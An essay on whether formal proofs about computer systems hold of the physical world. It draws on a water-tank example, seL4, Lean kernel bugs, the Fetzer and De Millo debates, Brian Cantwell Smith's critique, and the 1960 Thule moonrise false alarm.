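# The gap between model and reality: do proofs about models hold of the world?

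## What does a formal proof about a computer system prove?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system behaves as it should. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover every input, and engineers use proofs where mistakes would have serious consequences. When *Trusting Computations* appeared in 2012, hardware designers already used formal verification routinely, but verified compilers and operating systems were still research topics. Researchers have since verified operating-system kernels, cryptographic code and distributed systems. A persistent difficulty is that a proof is about mathematical objects, while a computer is a physical device.

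To prove anything about a system, someone must first describe it mathematically. This description, called the model, includes some features of the program, the machine or the surroundings and leaves out the rest. Someone must also write the specification, a precise statement of how the system must behave. The specification is meant to serve a requirement, a condition that people want to hold in the world, such as no flood or no leaked password. People usually first express the requirement in ordinary language. A formal proof is a series of steps from the model to the specification, each following fixed rules of logic. Because the rules are mechanical, a program called a proof checker can check every step and reject the proof if any step fails.

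Verification means showing that the system, as modelled, satisfies its specification, and a proof checker can help with that. Validation means checking that the model and the specification fit the world and the system's purpose, which no proof checker does. NASA's software handbook describes validation as making sure that engineers have defined the right behaviours for the conditions in which the system will operate.

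### A tank that cannot overflow

Suppose a water tank holds 100 litres and an open valve lets in 2 litres a second. A controller reads the level once a second and shuts the valve when it reads 97 litres or more. The requirement is that the floor stays dry. The specification is that the level always stays below 99 litres, which leaves a litre to spare.

For the model, write x(n) for the level at the n-th reading, and suppose that the tank starts below 97 litres and that nothing drains out. Two rules then describe everything that can happen:

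- If x(n) is 97 or more, the valve shuts at once and the level stays put: x(n+1) = x(n).
- If x(n) is below 97, the valve stays open for another second: x(n+1) = x(n) + 2.

The proof is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds at the start and that if it holds at one reading, it holds at the next. At the start x(0) is below 97, so it is below 99. Suppose that x(n) is below 99. If x(n) is 97 or more, the next level equals x(n), so it is also below 99. If x(n) is below 97, the next level is x(n) + 2, which is below 97 + 2 = 99. So every reading is below 99. The level never falls between readings, so it cannot exceed the value at the next reading and stays below 99 then too.

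A condition of this kind is an invariant, which Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues (1995) define in *The algorithmic analysis of hybrid systems* as a set of states that no run of the system can leave when it starts from a permitted initial state. "The level stays below 99" is also a safety property, a statement that something bad never happens. The tank proof uses an old inductive method, which Lamport (1977) extended in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* to programs in which several processes run at once. In a later note on the paper, he recalled that it also introduced the word "safety" for such properties, and "liveness" for statements that something good eventually happens.

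If a real valve takes 2 seconds to close and water runs at the full rate until it does, another 4 litres enter the tank after the reading that triggers the closing. That reading is from 97 to just under 99, so the level ends between 101 and just under 103, and the tank overflows every time it fills. If the flow instead tapered off evenly over the 2 seconds, only 2 litres would enter, and the tank would overflow only when the triggering reading was above 98.

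The proof contains no mistake, and a checker would still accept it after the flood. The error is in the model's rule that the valve shuts at once, which was false of this valve. A difference like this between what a model allows and what the modelled thing can do is called a model-reality gap.

This gap is easy to repair once someone notices it. If the model includes the delay and the threshold is lowered to 94 litres, the triggering reading is below 96, the delay adds at most 4, and the level stays below 100. Alur and colleagues did the same for a tank in which the level rises 1 inch a second with the pump on, falls 2 inches a second with it off, and the pump responds 2 seconds after the signal. Their monitor signals at 10 inches and at 5, and they proved that the level stays between 1 and 12. The delay uses up the whole margin in both directions (10 + 2 = 12 and 5 − 4 = 1), so a pump that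 took 3 seconds would break the guarantee. A benchmark tank in the collection of HSolver, a verification tool, has a looser version in which the valve may start to open at 5.55 and must do so by 5.45. A proof about that version depends on the valve starting to open within that range, rather than at an exact point.

### What the proof leaves on trust

The tank proof establishes a conditional statement. If the valve shuts at once, the inflow is 2 litres a second and the readings are accurate and punctual, then the level stays below 99. *Extracting Herbrand trees from Coq* (2013) gives the general form as U ⇒ V, where V is the specification and U stands for the assumptions about components that nobody has verified. If the level reaches 99, the engineer can conclude that something in U was false. The correctness theorem for CompCert, a far larger project, has the same form. CompCert is a compiler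 (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with a machine-checked proof of correctness. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) states that if the compiler succeeds and the source program does nothing that the C language leaves undefined, then the resulting code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

Logic can test the premises only for contradictions. Contradictory premises prove every statement, including both "the tank overflows" and "the tank never overflows". *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a 2010 work on detecting subverted compilers, guards against this by having a program find an example that satisfies all the premises together. It treats separately the question of whether the premises describe the real world. The two questions are rightly separate, because premises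 can be consistent and still false. Assuming that a valve shuts instantly involves no contradiction, but the real valve takes time to close.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be right for the proof to mean what it claims, but that the proof does not itself check. The survey *QED at Large* (2020) traces the idea to Rushby's 1981 work on computer security, and lists among its parts the formal models of components, the components that have no model, and the tools that check the proof. *Metamath Zero* (2019) points out that "trusted" here means correctness-critical, whether or not the thing deserves trust. Much can be moved out of the base. In *An Answer to the Bose-Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (2020), for example, the search program is outside the base because it produced a certificate that a separately verified checker confirmed. The proof-checking part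 of Isabelle/HOL, the proof assistant used to verify that checker, remains in the base.

### Where a proof and the world can part

The machine that runs the program may do things that the model does not include. If the tank controller's processor stalls and misses one reading, the level can climb by 4 litres instead of 2 and approach 101 even with a perfect valve. The same is true of seL4, one of the best-known verified systems, which is an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls memory and keeps other programs apart). According to the project's *What the Proofs Assume*, the proof assumes, among other things, that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code for ARM processors are correct and that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The proof does not cover a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory, or Rowhammer, an attack that changes memory cells without writing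 to them. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, observe that a successful Rowhammer attack on a verified system does not refute the theorem, because the theorem is about a model in which a cell changes only when something writes to it.

"Machine" here includes the software that the program runs on. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant, a tool for writing and checking formal proofs. In 2026 AI agents used it to write a compression library called lean-zip and prove its core correct. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with about 105 million malformed or unusual inputs. The attempt found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found one in Lean's runtime, the C++ layer that allocates memory for every Lean program. A 156-byte file was enough to trigger it. The attempt also found a crash in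 the part of lean-zip that reads archive headers, which nobody had proved anything about.

The slow valve is part of the environment, as are a burst main that raises the inflow and a float sensor that sticks. For seL4, the environment includes devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proof requires that such devices be absent or work correctly. In security work, the environment includes an attacker, and the theorem covers only attackers limited to the abilities in the model. Murray and van Oorschot discuss a proof that programs on an ARM processor cannot leak data to each other. Its model includes registers, memory and a few other parts of the processor's state, but no clock, so the proof does not cover an attacker who learns secrets by timing operations.

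A valid proof can also establish the wrong property. "The level stays below 99 litres" is true of a tank whose valve is welded shut, but the household gets no water. One of the main theorems about lean-zip states that for any input under a gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. This is a valuable guarantee, but on its own it would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, because it doesn't require the output to be smaller. Such gaps are harder to find in longer specifications. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it. seL4's own summary of its proofs warns that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture, and the Lean manual tells readers to separate whether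 a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means.

The remaining risk is in the proof tools. Most proof assistants confine it to a small checker, the kernel, which every proof has to pass, but kernels have bugs too. The Lean release of 22 July 2026 fixed one that let a malicious program get a proof of "False" accepted, and any theorem follows from "False". Six days later, another release fixed a second bug with the same effect, which got past even the procedure that Lean's developers recommend for untrusted proofs. The developers encourage other people to write independent kernels because disagreement between two kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean, 2026, presentation). This check can fail when each kernel has a different bug. Ramana Kumar, who found one of the July bugs, built a proof that exploited it together with an unrelated bug in nanoda, an independent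 kernel that did not share the Lean bug.

Users can enlarge the trusted base without noticing. Lean has a feature that lets the compiler run a calculation and makes the kernel accept the result without checking it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used this feature to "prove" the theorem. Given a request for one character at an extremely distant position in a text, Lean's logical definition returned nothing, but the compiled code returned the whole text. These conflicting results gave a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved. The kernel itself was sound, and users could see the proof's dependence on the compiler by running a command that lists its axioms.

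For an honest engineer with an ordinary proof, the proof tools are probably the smallest risk. Both July bugs required someone to attack the checker on purpose. The seL4 project likewise advises anyone worried about the proof to worry instead about the assumptions made about hardware and low-level code, which are much more likely to cause trouble. This advice is less reliable when proofs come from sources with a reason to cheat or from no accountable source, and Lean's manual already groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones.

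### The objection

At its strongest, the objection is that a proof reaches a conclusion only about a model. Applying that conclusion to the tank in the basement requires a further claim, that the tank does only what the model allows, and no proof can supply it. Modelling the valve in more detail, with its spring and its rust, produces a bigger model and raises the same question about it. The claim has to rest on measurement, testing and judgement, the kind of evidence people hoped to get beyond by using proof. If the claim is false, nothing in the proof will show it. The premises most likely to do harm are those nobody wrote down. For example, the premise that a memory cell changes only when something writes to it followed from how the model represented memory, so it never appeared in a list for an engineer to sign. On this view, a proof raises confidence by more than it lowers risk. Murray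 and van Oorschot found some support for this in February 2018, when Google returned over 8,300 pages that mention seL4 alongside words such as "unhackable" or "bug free", though the project's own FAQ explains why its proofs guarantee no such thing.

Nobody disputes that proofs have premises, and the people who verify systems usually admit this readily. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) began their account of the seL4 proof by claiming that complete formal verification is the only known way to guarantee that a system is free of programming errors, and a few lines later stated that they assume the compiler, assembly code and hardware are correct. The seL4 project acknowledges on its assumptions page that "there will always be some bottom level of assumptions about the physical world".

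People disagree about whether the premises can be made trustworthy enough. Defenders of verification hold that a short explicit list of premises is a large improvement on earlier practice. Klein told a general audience in 2009 that the seL4 proof takes 7,500 lines of C code "out of the equation", so that an attacker or a reviewer need only look at what remains. The list can also get shorter. On some processors, the seL4 project has since verified the compiler's output and no longer has to trust the compiler. Murray and van Oorschot accept much of this but call proof a brittle form of assurance, because once a single premise fails it is hard to tell how much of the guarantee survives. The tank example supports their view. With the slow valve, the original theorem gives no bound, and someone had to think of doing a new calculation to get the figure of 103 litres.

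How serious this is depends a good deal on the premise. A technician with a stopwatch can test a thousand times whether a valve shuts within 2 seconds, and add a margin for wear. The seL4 proof of confidentiality rests on the premise that the model includes every channel through which information could leak. No similar test can confirm that premise, and the project openly states that it is false.

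## Is it a mistake to speak of proving a program correct?

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), C. A. R. Hoare, one of the founders of program verification, called programming an exact science. His reason was that a person can in principle work out all the consequences of running a program "in any given environment" from its text alone, "by means of purely deductive reasoning". He also looked forward to a time when people would have established the correctness of a program, its compiler and the computer's hardware with mathematical certainty, and could predict the program's results with a confidence "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". University at Buffalo's *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), a bibliography of the dispute that followed, opens with these claims.

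Two famous papers attacked the hope of proving programs correct, on different grounds. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis doubted that anyone would ever have good reason to believe a long proof about a program. The philosopher James Fetzer doubted that even a flawless proof could guarantee what happens when the program runs. Only Fetzer's argument is mainly about the gap between model and reality.

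### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A written proof is not enough, because many published proofs are wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. In a more recent case, an American and a Japanese team reached contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find an error in the other's. The Japanese team reconsidered its result only when a third group produced a new proof that supported the American one.

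On this account, people come to believe a theorem by working with it. The author explains it to colleagues, and referees and readers read through it. Those who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it, use it in other proofs and connect it with other fields. By 1979 mathematicians had over fifty proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about whole numbers, and each proof added to their confidence in it.

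De Millo and colleagues then argued that proofs about programs can never go through this process. Such proofs are long but shallow, mostly chains of simple substitutions. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, which nobody would choose to read. Nobody would reuse it either, since a proof about one program need not carry over to another that differs by a single line. People would have to believe it blindly or not at all, so they concluded that program verification was "bound to fail".

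This argument concerns trust in proofs, which is a separate matter from whether a proved theorem fits the world. If a thousand mathematicians had read, taught and generalised the proof about the water tank, they would have been right to believe it, and a tank with a slow valve would still overflow. A reader might ask how fast the valve shuts, but would then be checking the model rather than the proof.

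Even as an argument about trust, it has a weak step, because people can have good reason to believe a proof that nobody has read if a machine has checked it. In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft note, McCarthy (1989), another founder of the field, recalled that researchers had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand. Checkers have bugs, as Lean's kernel did, but one checker serves for many proofs, so it is practical to apply the social process to the checker instead of the proofs and examine it closely, as people do with the independent kernels that Lean's developers collect on a public site.

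De Millo and colleagues had considered automation and ruled it out. They cited Albert Meyer's result about a computer that could decide the truth of every formula up to about a thousand bits long in a certain simple theory. Even with components the size of a proton, it would have to fill the observable universe. But a verifier has to settle only the formulas that come up in practice, and people can help it find the proofs. They also predicted that a verifier would never output "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. Nobody had verified a working system in 1979, so the prediction was reasonable, but CompCert and seL4 have since refuted it.

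Other parts of the paper do bear on the gap, and they have held up better. People's requirements are informal and programs are formal, so getting from one to the other must involve an informal step, which no formal proof can cover. Specifications of real systems are also as messy as the systems. The payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. The paper reports an estimate that over half the code of a real production system consists of user interfaces and error messages, which have no tidy mathematical definition.

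The paper also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove its safeguards, so that when it does fail, the failure is massive. Its example was Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, whose designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified. A proof can make a system less safe in this way even if the proof contains no mistake.

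The paper also had an effect outside universities. In his *Letter to the Editor*, Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, thanked the journal for explaining why he should not look for correctness proofs. The paper still annoyed people forty years later. In *a polemical overreach*, Lipton (2019) says the editor of an anthology of classic computer science papers told him that a colleague wanted the paper left out.

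### Fetzer's argument

Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had confused real formal proofs with the sketches that mathematicians publish. His own argument, in *Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988), does not depend on who reads what. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract objects, whose properties follow from axioms and definitions.
2. An algorithm is an abstract object, but a program that a machine can execute is part of a physical system of causes and effects.
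3. People can learn how a physical system behaves only from experience, and what they learn from experience is always uncertain.
4. Therefore no proof can guarantee what a program will do when it runs.

Fetzer distinguished "absolute" verification, which is conclusive proof about abstract objects, from "relative" verification, which is reasoning about physical systems and is never conclusive. Only relative verification applies to computers, so he wrote that a completely reliable method for guaranteeing how programs perform was "not even a theoretical possibility".

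The conclusion follows from the premises, and the premises are hard to deny. Most respondents accepted more of the premises than their tone suggested. The two sides mainly disputed whether anyone had ever promised such a guarantee, and how much it matters that nobody can give one.

### Had anyone promised certainty?

In *Editorial Process Verification*, an angry letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that he had cited no published claim of "conclusive absolute verification", that many technical papers carefully set out the limits of proofs, and that he had attacked a straw man. Fetzer answered that the phrase might be his, but the idea was in the works he had cited by Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. He added that he was not responsible if Hoare's position was a straw man.

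The evidence on this point is mixed, partly because of a misquotation. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the dispute in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) and quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment". Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, complained that this made Hoare's claim look cruder than it was. He also noted that in 1986 Hoare had called computers mathematical machines but immediately added that "all the actual evidence is against" such principles. Barwise admitted that he had copied the sentence from Fetzer without checking the original, but argued that the missing words do not settle the question. An "environment" can be the physical surroundings of a computer or a mathematical description of them. If Hoare meant the physical surroundings, Fetzer's argument applies and the claim is false. If he meant the description,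 the claim can be true, but the proof is useful only as far as the description fits the actual surroundings.

Hoare's remark about electronics shows that he never claimed certainty about a physical machine. His exception is too narrow, however, because it covers a broken component but not a slow valve, an attacker who measures the program's running time, or a specification that was itself a mistake.

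Others made claims closer to the view Fetzer attacked. McCarthy, who rejected Fetzer's conclusions, described the goal of verification as "to eliminate testing the program on cases". Yet his note also lists five ways a verified program can still go wrong, from a failing machine to a specification that doesn't match what the customer wanted, and these are reasons to keep testing. McCarthy's stated goal and the missing error handling in Euclid suggest that Fetzer was attacking a real habit of thought, though careful researchers would not have defended it if challenged.

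### Attempts at refutation

Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, argues in *Fetzer* (2019) that a few lines are enough to refute Fetzer. To verify a program, he says, is to compare it with a specification. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", any behaviour satisfies it. One step of logic then proves that the program meets the specification, even for a real program on real hardware, so verification is possible.

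This counterexample refutes the claim that no running program can be proved to satisfy a specification. But for the water tank, such a specification would be "the level stays below 99 litres or it does not". The proof holds whatever the tank does because it uses no facts about the tank. Once a specification forbids something that the machine could physically do, the proof needs a premise about the machine, and Fetzer's argument applies to that premise. His conclusion therefore still holds for every specification that anyone would want verified. Ladkin adds that dependability also requires checking that the specification is correct.

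The computer scientist Reiner Hähnle argues that Fetzer confuses programs with code. *Program and Code* (Hähnle, 2022) reserves "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what a machine executes. Fetzer's fallacy, on this view, is to infer that nobody can verify programs because nobody can verify code. The distinction is useful, but as a refutation it is partly a matter of vocabulary, because Fetzer also allowed proofs about a mathematical object, which he called the algorithm, and used "program" for something that runs. The confusion also occurs among people who work on verification. E. G. Daylight accuses Andrew Appel and colleagues of using "program" for both things within a single sentence.

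Hähnle's better argument is that the gap between program and code is small in practice. The tools that translate programs into code introduce very few errors, hardware detects and corrects many of its own faults, and researchers who know about the gap design their methods around it. These claims all rest on experience, so they support Fetzer's premise that only experience connects the proof to the machine, but they make his conclusion much less alarming.

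Hähnle also shows that the same program can be represented by different mathematical objects. For example, a Java procedure written to return its input plus one does not always do so. Java stores these integers in 32 bits, so the largest is 2,147,483,647, and adding one to it gives −2,147,483,648. A verifier can model this wrap-around exactly, but doing so makes even multiplication hard to specify. Most verification tools therefore offer the option of treating the integers as unbounded, which is wrong in general but harmless if the numbers stay within the 32-bit range. Someone has to decide which model suits the program's intended use, and Hähnle concedes that Fetzer's criticism applies if nobody does.

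### Program verification as applied mathematics

Several of Fetzer's critics replied that if his argument counted against program verification, it would count equally against physics. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young made this point about logic gates, the tiny circuits that make up processors. They wrote that a physical gate does not always behave like the mathematical function that describes it, but that the difference is small enough to ignore, and that denying any relation between the two means denying that physical science is possible. They considered verification a physical science, whose aim is highly accurate prediction. John Dobson and Brian Randell similarly held that a proof rules out only certain kinds of error, and that experience can refute the hypothesis that a program will run correctly but never prove it.

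Barwise thought that these critics had given up the mathematics too quickly. Mathematicians can prove theorems about a model with certainty, and the theorems then apply to the world to the extent that the model fits it. Forgetting that these are two steps, and treating the model as if it were the thing modelled, is a mistake he called the Fallacy of Identification. A mathematician can do this harmlessly while working on a proof, but has to stop once the proof is finished. Applied mathematics can give well-justified belief about the world, but not certainty. Barwise judged that models of computers are better than most in this respect, because people designed the machines and know how they work.

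This answers Fetzer's pessimism better than any attempt to refute him. Fetzer separates certain knowledge from uncertain knowledge but treats all uncertain knowledge alike. The contrast between a valve's closing time and seL4's premise about leaks showed that uncertainty comes in degrees, and an engineer needs to know the degree. However, the reply about gates is too reassuring as a general rule, because Rowhammer exploits just such a small difference between a memory cell and its mathematical description.

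Barwise was also less hopeful about the rest of the system. Building on work by the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, he distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a computer system, which has to do a task in the world. A model of the system must therefore include the environment and the users, with their beliefs, desires and skill with a mouse. He wrote that this is harder than modelling the solar system.

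McCarthy made a similar distinction using terms from the philosophy of language, which separates what a speaker does in giving a command from the command's effect. For a program that controls landings at an airport, the "illocutionary" specification relates inputs to outputs. For example, the program must clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program satisfies this specification is a purely mathematical question. The "perlocutionary" specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors being accurate, radios working, pilots obeying and no aircraft ignoring the system. In the terms used here, that is a requirement. Proving that the program meets it requires a mathematical theory of pilots and aircraft, and the result is then as trustworthy as that theory.

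Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, returned to the dispute in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025). He agrees that theorems are about models and that every model simplifies. He thinks Fetzer's argument works only against people who believe verification lets them abandon testing, and he prefers the criticism by Avra Cohn, a verification researcher who objected to exaggerated claims about what proofs had covered. Gerwin Klein told him that the seL4 team still tests code that the proof assumes to be correct, configurations it does not cover, timing, and whether the kernel works with other software. The team also tests the verified code to confirm that it offers the functions people intended.

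Testing provides the empirical evidence that Fetzer argues is needed, but Paulson points out that it reveals less about software than about a car. A driver who has tried a car on a few roads can guess how it will handle others. A program can work perfectly until one combination of inputs makes it fail, like a car that explodes when 26 leaves blow underneath it. So tests can show whether the model resembles the machine, but they cannot replace the proof.

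It is not a mistake to speak of proving a program correct, provided that the speaker means the program as modelled and can say what the model is. To say the same of a running machine, without that qualification, is to claim more than any proof can establish, and Fetzer was right to object to it. But he was wrong if he thought that proofs have little value without certainty about the machine.

### When machines write the proofs

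The argument about unread proofs has new force now that AI systems write proofs. According to Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post by Ivan Gavran, the 1979 paper is right that turning informal requirements into specifications loses something and that reliability also takes peer review, layered defences and economic compromise. The paper's claim that automatic verification is out of reach has held up least well. Gavran's example is a recent Lean proof, written with AI help, of the safety of the Ben-Or protocol, a method by which several computers agree on a value.

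The new proofs closely match the 1979 description. The link blog skybrian quotes a reader's account of a formal proof that OpenAI's model Sol produced in June 2026. The proof was 1.2 million lines of Lean, written in three weeks and "sometimes horrible", but the reader soon accepted that it contained a proof of some very hard theorems. That acceptance rests on the checker and on people having read the statements of the theorems, not on anyone reading all 1.2 million lines.

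People are also less able to fall back on doing such work by hand. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to formalise a 166-page paper by OpenAI, whereas OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the paper's proof in Lean. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a textbook page. That figure is a guess, but the difference would still be huge if it were ten times too high.

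A checker cannot supply the understanding that mathematicians get from reading each other's work. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher describes how an AI system solved an open problem he had posed. He was glad to know the answer but found the proof hard to follow and short on intuition. This matters less for a water tank, since the household only wants a dry floor. Engineers who rely on a proof can leave its steps to the checker, but they have to read what it proves and what it assumes. Otherwise they will not know, as De Millo and colleagues put it, within what limits the program will work.

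Another 1979 argument may be stronger now than when it appeared. De Millo and colleagues held that a proof has value only if people derive the program and its specification independently, and that in practice they keep changing each to suit the other. Gavran finds this weak, because when the two conflict, a human decides which one to change, and only humans define what "correct" means. But in *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents studied three existing codebases, wrote the specifications and proved over 1,200 theorems with almost no human involvement. Agents that derive a specification from the code can copy the code's mistakes into it, and the proof will then succeed. The agents also found real bugs in drone autopilot software, which are better evidence of the method's value than the number of theorems, because an engineer can confirm a bug by running the code.

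## Can a program proved correct still be wrong about the world?

Barwise drew on the work of Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and at Stanford University. Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war in Budapest, at a congress of the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. He asked whether people could sleep more easily if programmers proved correct the software that controls nuclear warnings and launches, and he answered no.

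### The moonrise at Thule

Smith began with a false alarm at the American Ballistic Missile Early Warning System's radar station in Thule, Greenland, which was used to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. On 5 October 1960, the system indicated a large attack, but the radar was picking up the rising moon.

Declassified histories confirm the date, the place and the cause. Ray records in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the Air Defense Command, that the station had reached its first operational status only days earlier. The moonrise set off an alarm of level five, then the highest, at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The moon crossed the lower of the radar's two fan-shaped beams first and the upper one 20 minutes later. NORAD received no predictions of where missiles would land, so its staff treated the alarm as false. Strategic Air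 Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, did the same, according to Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*.

A radar works out distance from the time an echo takes to return. An echo from the edge of the search radar's range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, returns in about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echoes took 2.6 seconds, but Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that on the screens they looked exactly like echoes from much nearer missiles. The likely reason is that the radar had sent out more pulses before each echo returned, so the equipment matched the echo to a recent pulse and calculated a short distance.

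Accounts differ on how frightened people were. Time describes "a frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on runways. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the warning's stated certainty at 99.9 percent but notes that some sources describe a calm check and others a near panic. McManus (1996), a former radar technician at Thule, writes in the memoir *BMEWS* that the doors of NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain were locked for several hours. That detail must be wrong, because in 1960 NORAD's operations centre was still in a three-storey building at Ent Air Force Base. The declassified histories are better evidence, though the armed forces had no incentive to record a panic.

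According to Ray's history, the Air Force's 1957 requirement was for the system to reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement doesn't mention the moon. After the false alarm caused by the moon, others came from vehicles near the radar reflectors, signal generators that technicians used for maintenance, and satellites and their fragments. Engineers fixed each problem after it occurred. They might have foreseen the satellites, since the Air Force had drawn up the requirement within weeks of Sputnik's launch. A program proved to reject meteors and atmospheric effects could still have raised the alarm at moonrise.

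### Smith's argument

According to Smith, anyone who builds a computer system first forms a model of the problem, and every model leaves things out. A system for giving drugs to patients might represent absorption as proportional to body weight and ignore the patient's taste in music. The model behind some traffic lights represents vehicles as objects with enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so the lights can fail to respond to a bicycle. Smith did not regard these omissions as a fault, because a model that included everything would be too complicated to use.

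A correctness proof compares a program with its specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. If the model leaves out the moon, so do the program and the specification, and comparing them will not reveal the omission. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call this correctness, and proposed "relative consistency" instead.

A specification can fail to express what people want even when the subject is pure arithmetic. Smith imagined a program that takes a number C and returns two numbers A and B, with the specification that A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, gives it 14 and gets back 1 and 14. If the programmer adds a rule that neither answer may be 1, the program can still return −1 and −14.

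For physical objects, the list of missing conditions has no obvious end. Smith described a contract for a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees, use no more than 200 watts and hold half a cubic metre. A buyer would also expect it to weigh no more than a ton and not to fling out projectiles when someone opens the door. The manufacturer expects the buyer not to run it upside down or put a working toaster inside. Readers of contracts fill in such conditions using common sense, which computer programs in 1985 did not have.

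Model theory, a branch of mathematics, studies how descriptions relate to models, but Smith said that nobody had a comparable theory of how models relate to the world. He thought one reason was that logicians had developed their methods largely for mathematics, where the subject matter itself consists of abstract structures and the question hardly arises.

### Why action makes omissions dangerous

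Smith pointed out that computers are machines that "we plug in". They land aircraft and administer drugs, so an incomplete model can do more harm than it would if the computer only worked out consequences inside the model. A program may represent a patient by weight and age, but the drug acts on the whole patient, who may have an allergy that the model leaves out.

A system can also correct its model by acting. A robot arm that reaches for a wheel on a conveyor belt can use cameras and force sensors to check the wheel's position against its model. According to Smith, such learning requires adequate senses, the ability to judge what they report and revise the model, and the chance to recover from small mistakes. A system that launches nuclear missiles may never get that chance. Simulation is no substitute, because designers build the simulator from the same kind of model. If they left the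 moon out of the warning system, they will probably leave it out of the simulator too.

People can step in when a model fails, but proving anything about human behaviour is hard, so a designer who wants a proof has a reason to leave people out. Doing so also removes the ability to override a mistake. Smith suggested that governments use treaty negotiations to find ways of slowing their weapons systems down. He thought that a person with only seconds to decide would be in much the same position as a computer, because human reasoning also depends on partial models.

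Two later false alarms that Smith mentioned show the value of information from outside the part that has failed. In November 1979 NORAD's displays showed a full Soviet attack. Smith, like press reports at the time, blamed an operator who had mounted a training tape. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) shows that software simulating an attack had somehow passed into the live warning display, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged nobody could reproduce the exact failure. In Robert Gates's account, the president's national security adviser was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had reported no launches. In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s in messages giving the number of missiles launched. Bomber crews started their engines, but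 the sensors showed nothing unusual and commanders called off further action.

### The dispute over missile defence

When Smith spoke, the Reagan administration was planning the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a defence against nuclear missiles. Smith cited an estimate that it would need at least ten million lines of code. At the time, researchers could prove programs of up to several hundred lines correct, and even the later seL4 proof covered less than a thousandth of ten million lines. Smith also pointed out that nobody could test the finished system in the conditions it was meant for without a nuclear war.

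The software engineer David Parnas made the best-known case against the project. He resigned from a government panel on its computing in 1985 and set out his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. The software would have to tell warheads from decoys, but nobody on the American side could be certain of the characteristics of either before the battle. Nobody could test the software realistically beforehand. Programmers usually make large programs dependable by fixing faults that appear in use, and a missile attack would be over before they could fix any. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody would have good reason to trust it.

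The Eastport Study Group, which advised the project's managers, replied that the software was feasible if designers split the system into loosely connected parts, since they could then judge the whole from tests of its parts. This partly answers the worry about size, but it does not help with the decoys, because a test can include only decoys that the defenders have thought of.

### Ladkin's reply

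Long before he tried to refute Fetzer, Peter Ladkin defended verification against Smith. In *Limiting Program Verification* (1996), he argued that Smith had confused two kinds of model. A small aircraft in a wind tunnel is a separate object that resembles the real aircraft in some ways and differs from it in others, whereas an abstract description need not differ from its subject at all. "My jacket is red" is exactly true although it leaves out the jacket's size and pockets, and someone who counts five oranges can get the number right while ignoring many other facts about them. Smith had written that every abstraction does "a certain amount of violence" to its subject, and Ladkin replied that Smith had given no argument for this.

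Ladkin is right that leaving something out doesn't make a description false. But a proof that something bad never happens usually also needs the claim that nothing left out can affect the result. A missile in the Thule radar's beam would produce an echo, and that was still true when the moon rose. The mistake was to treat such echoes as if only missiles could produce them, when the moon could too.

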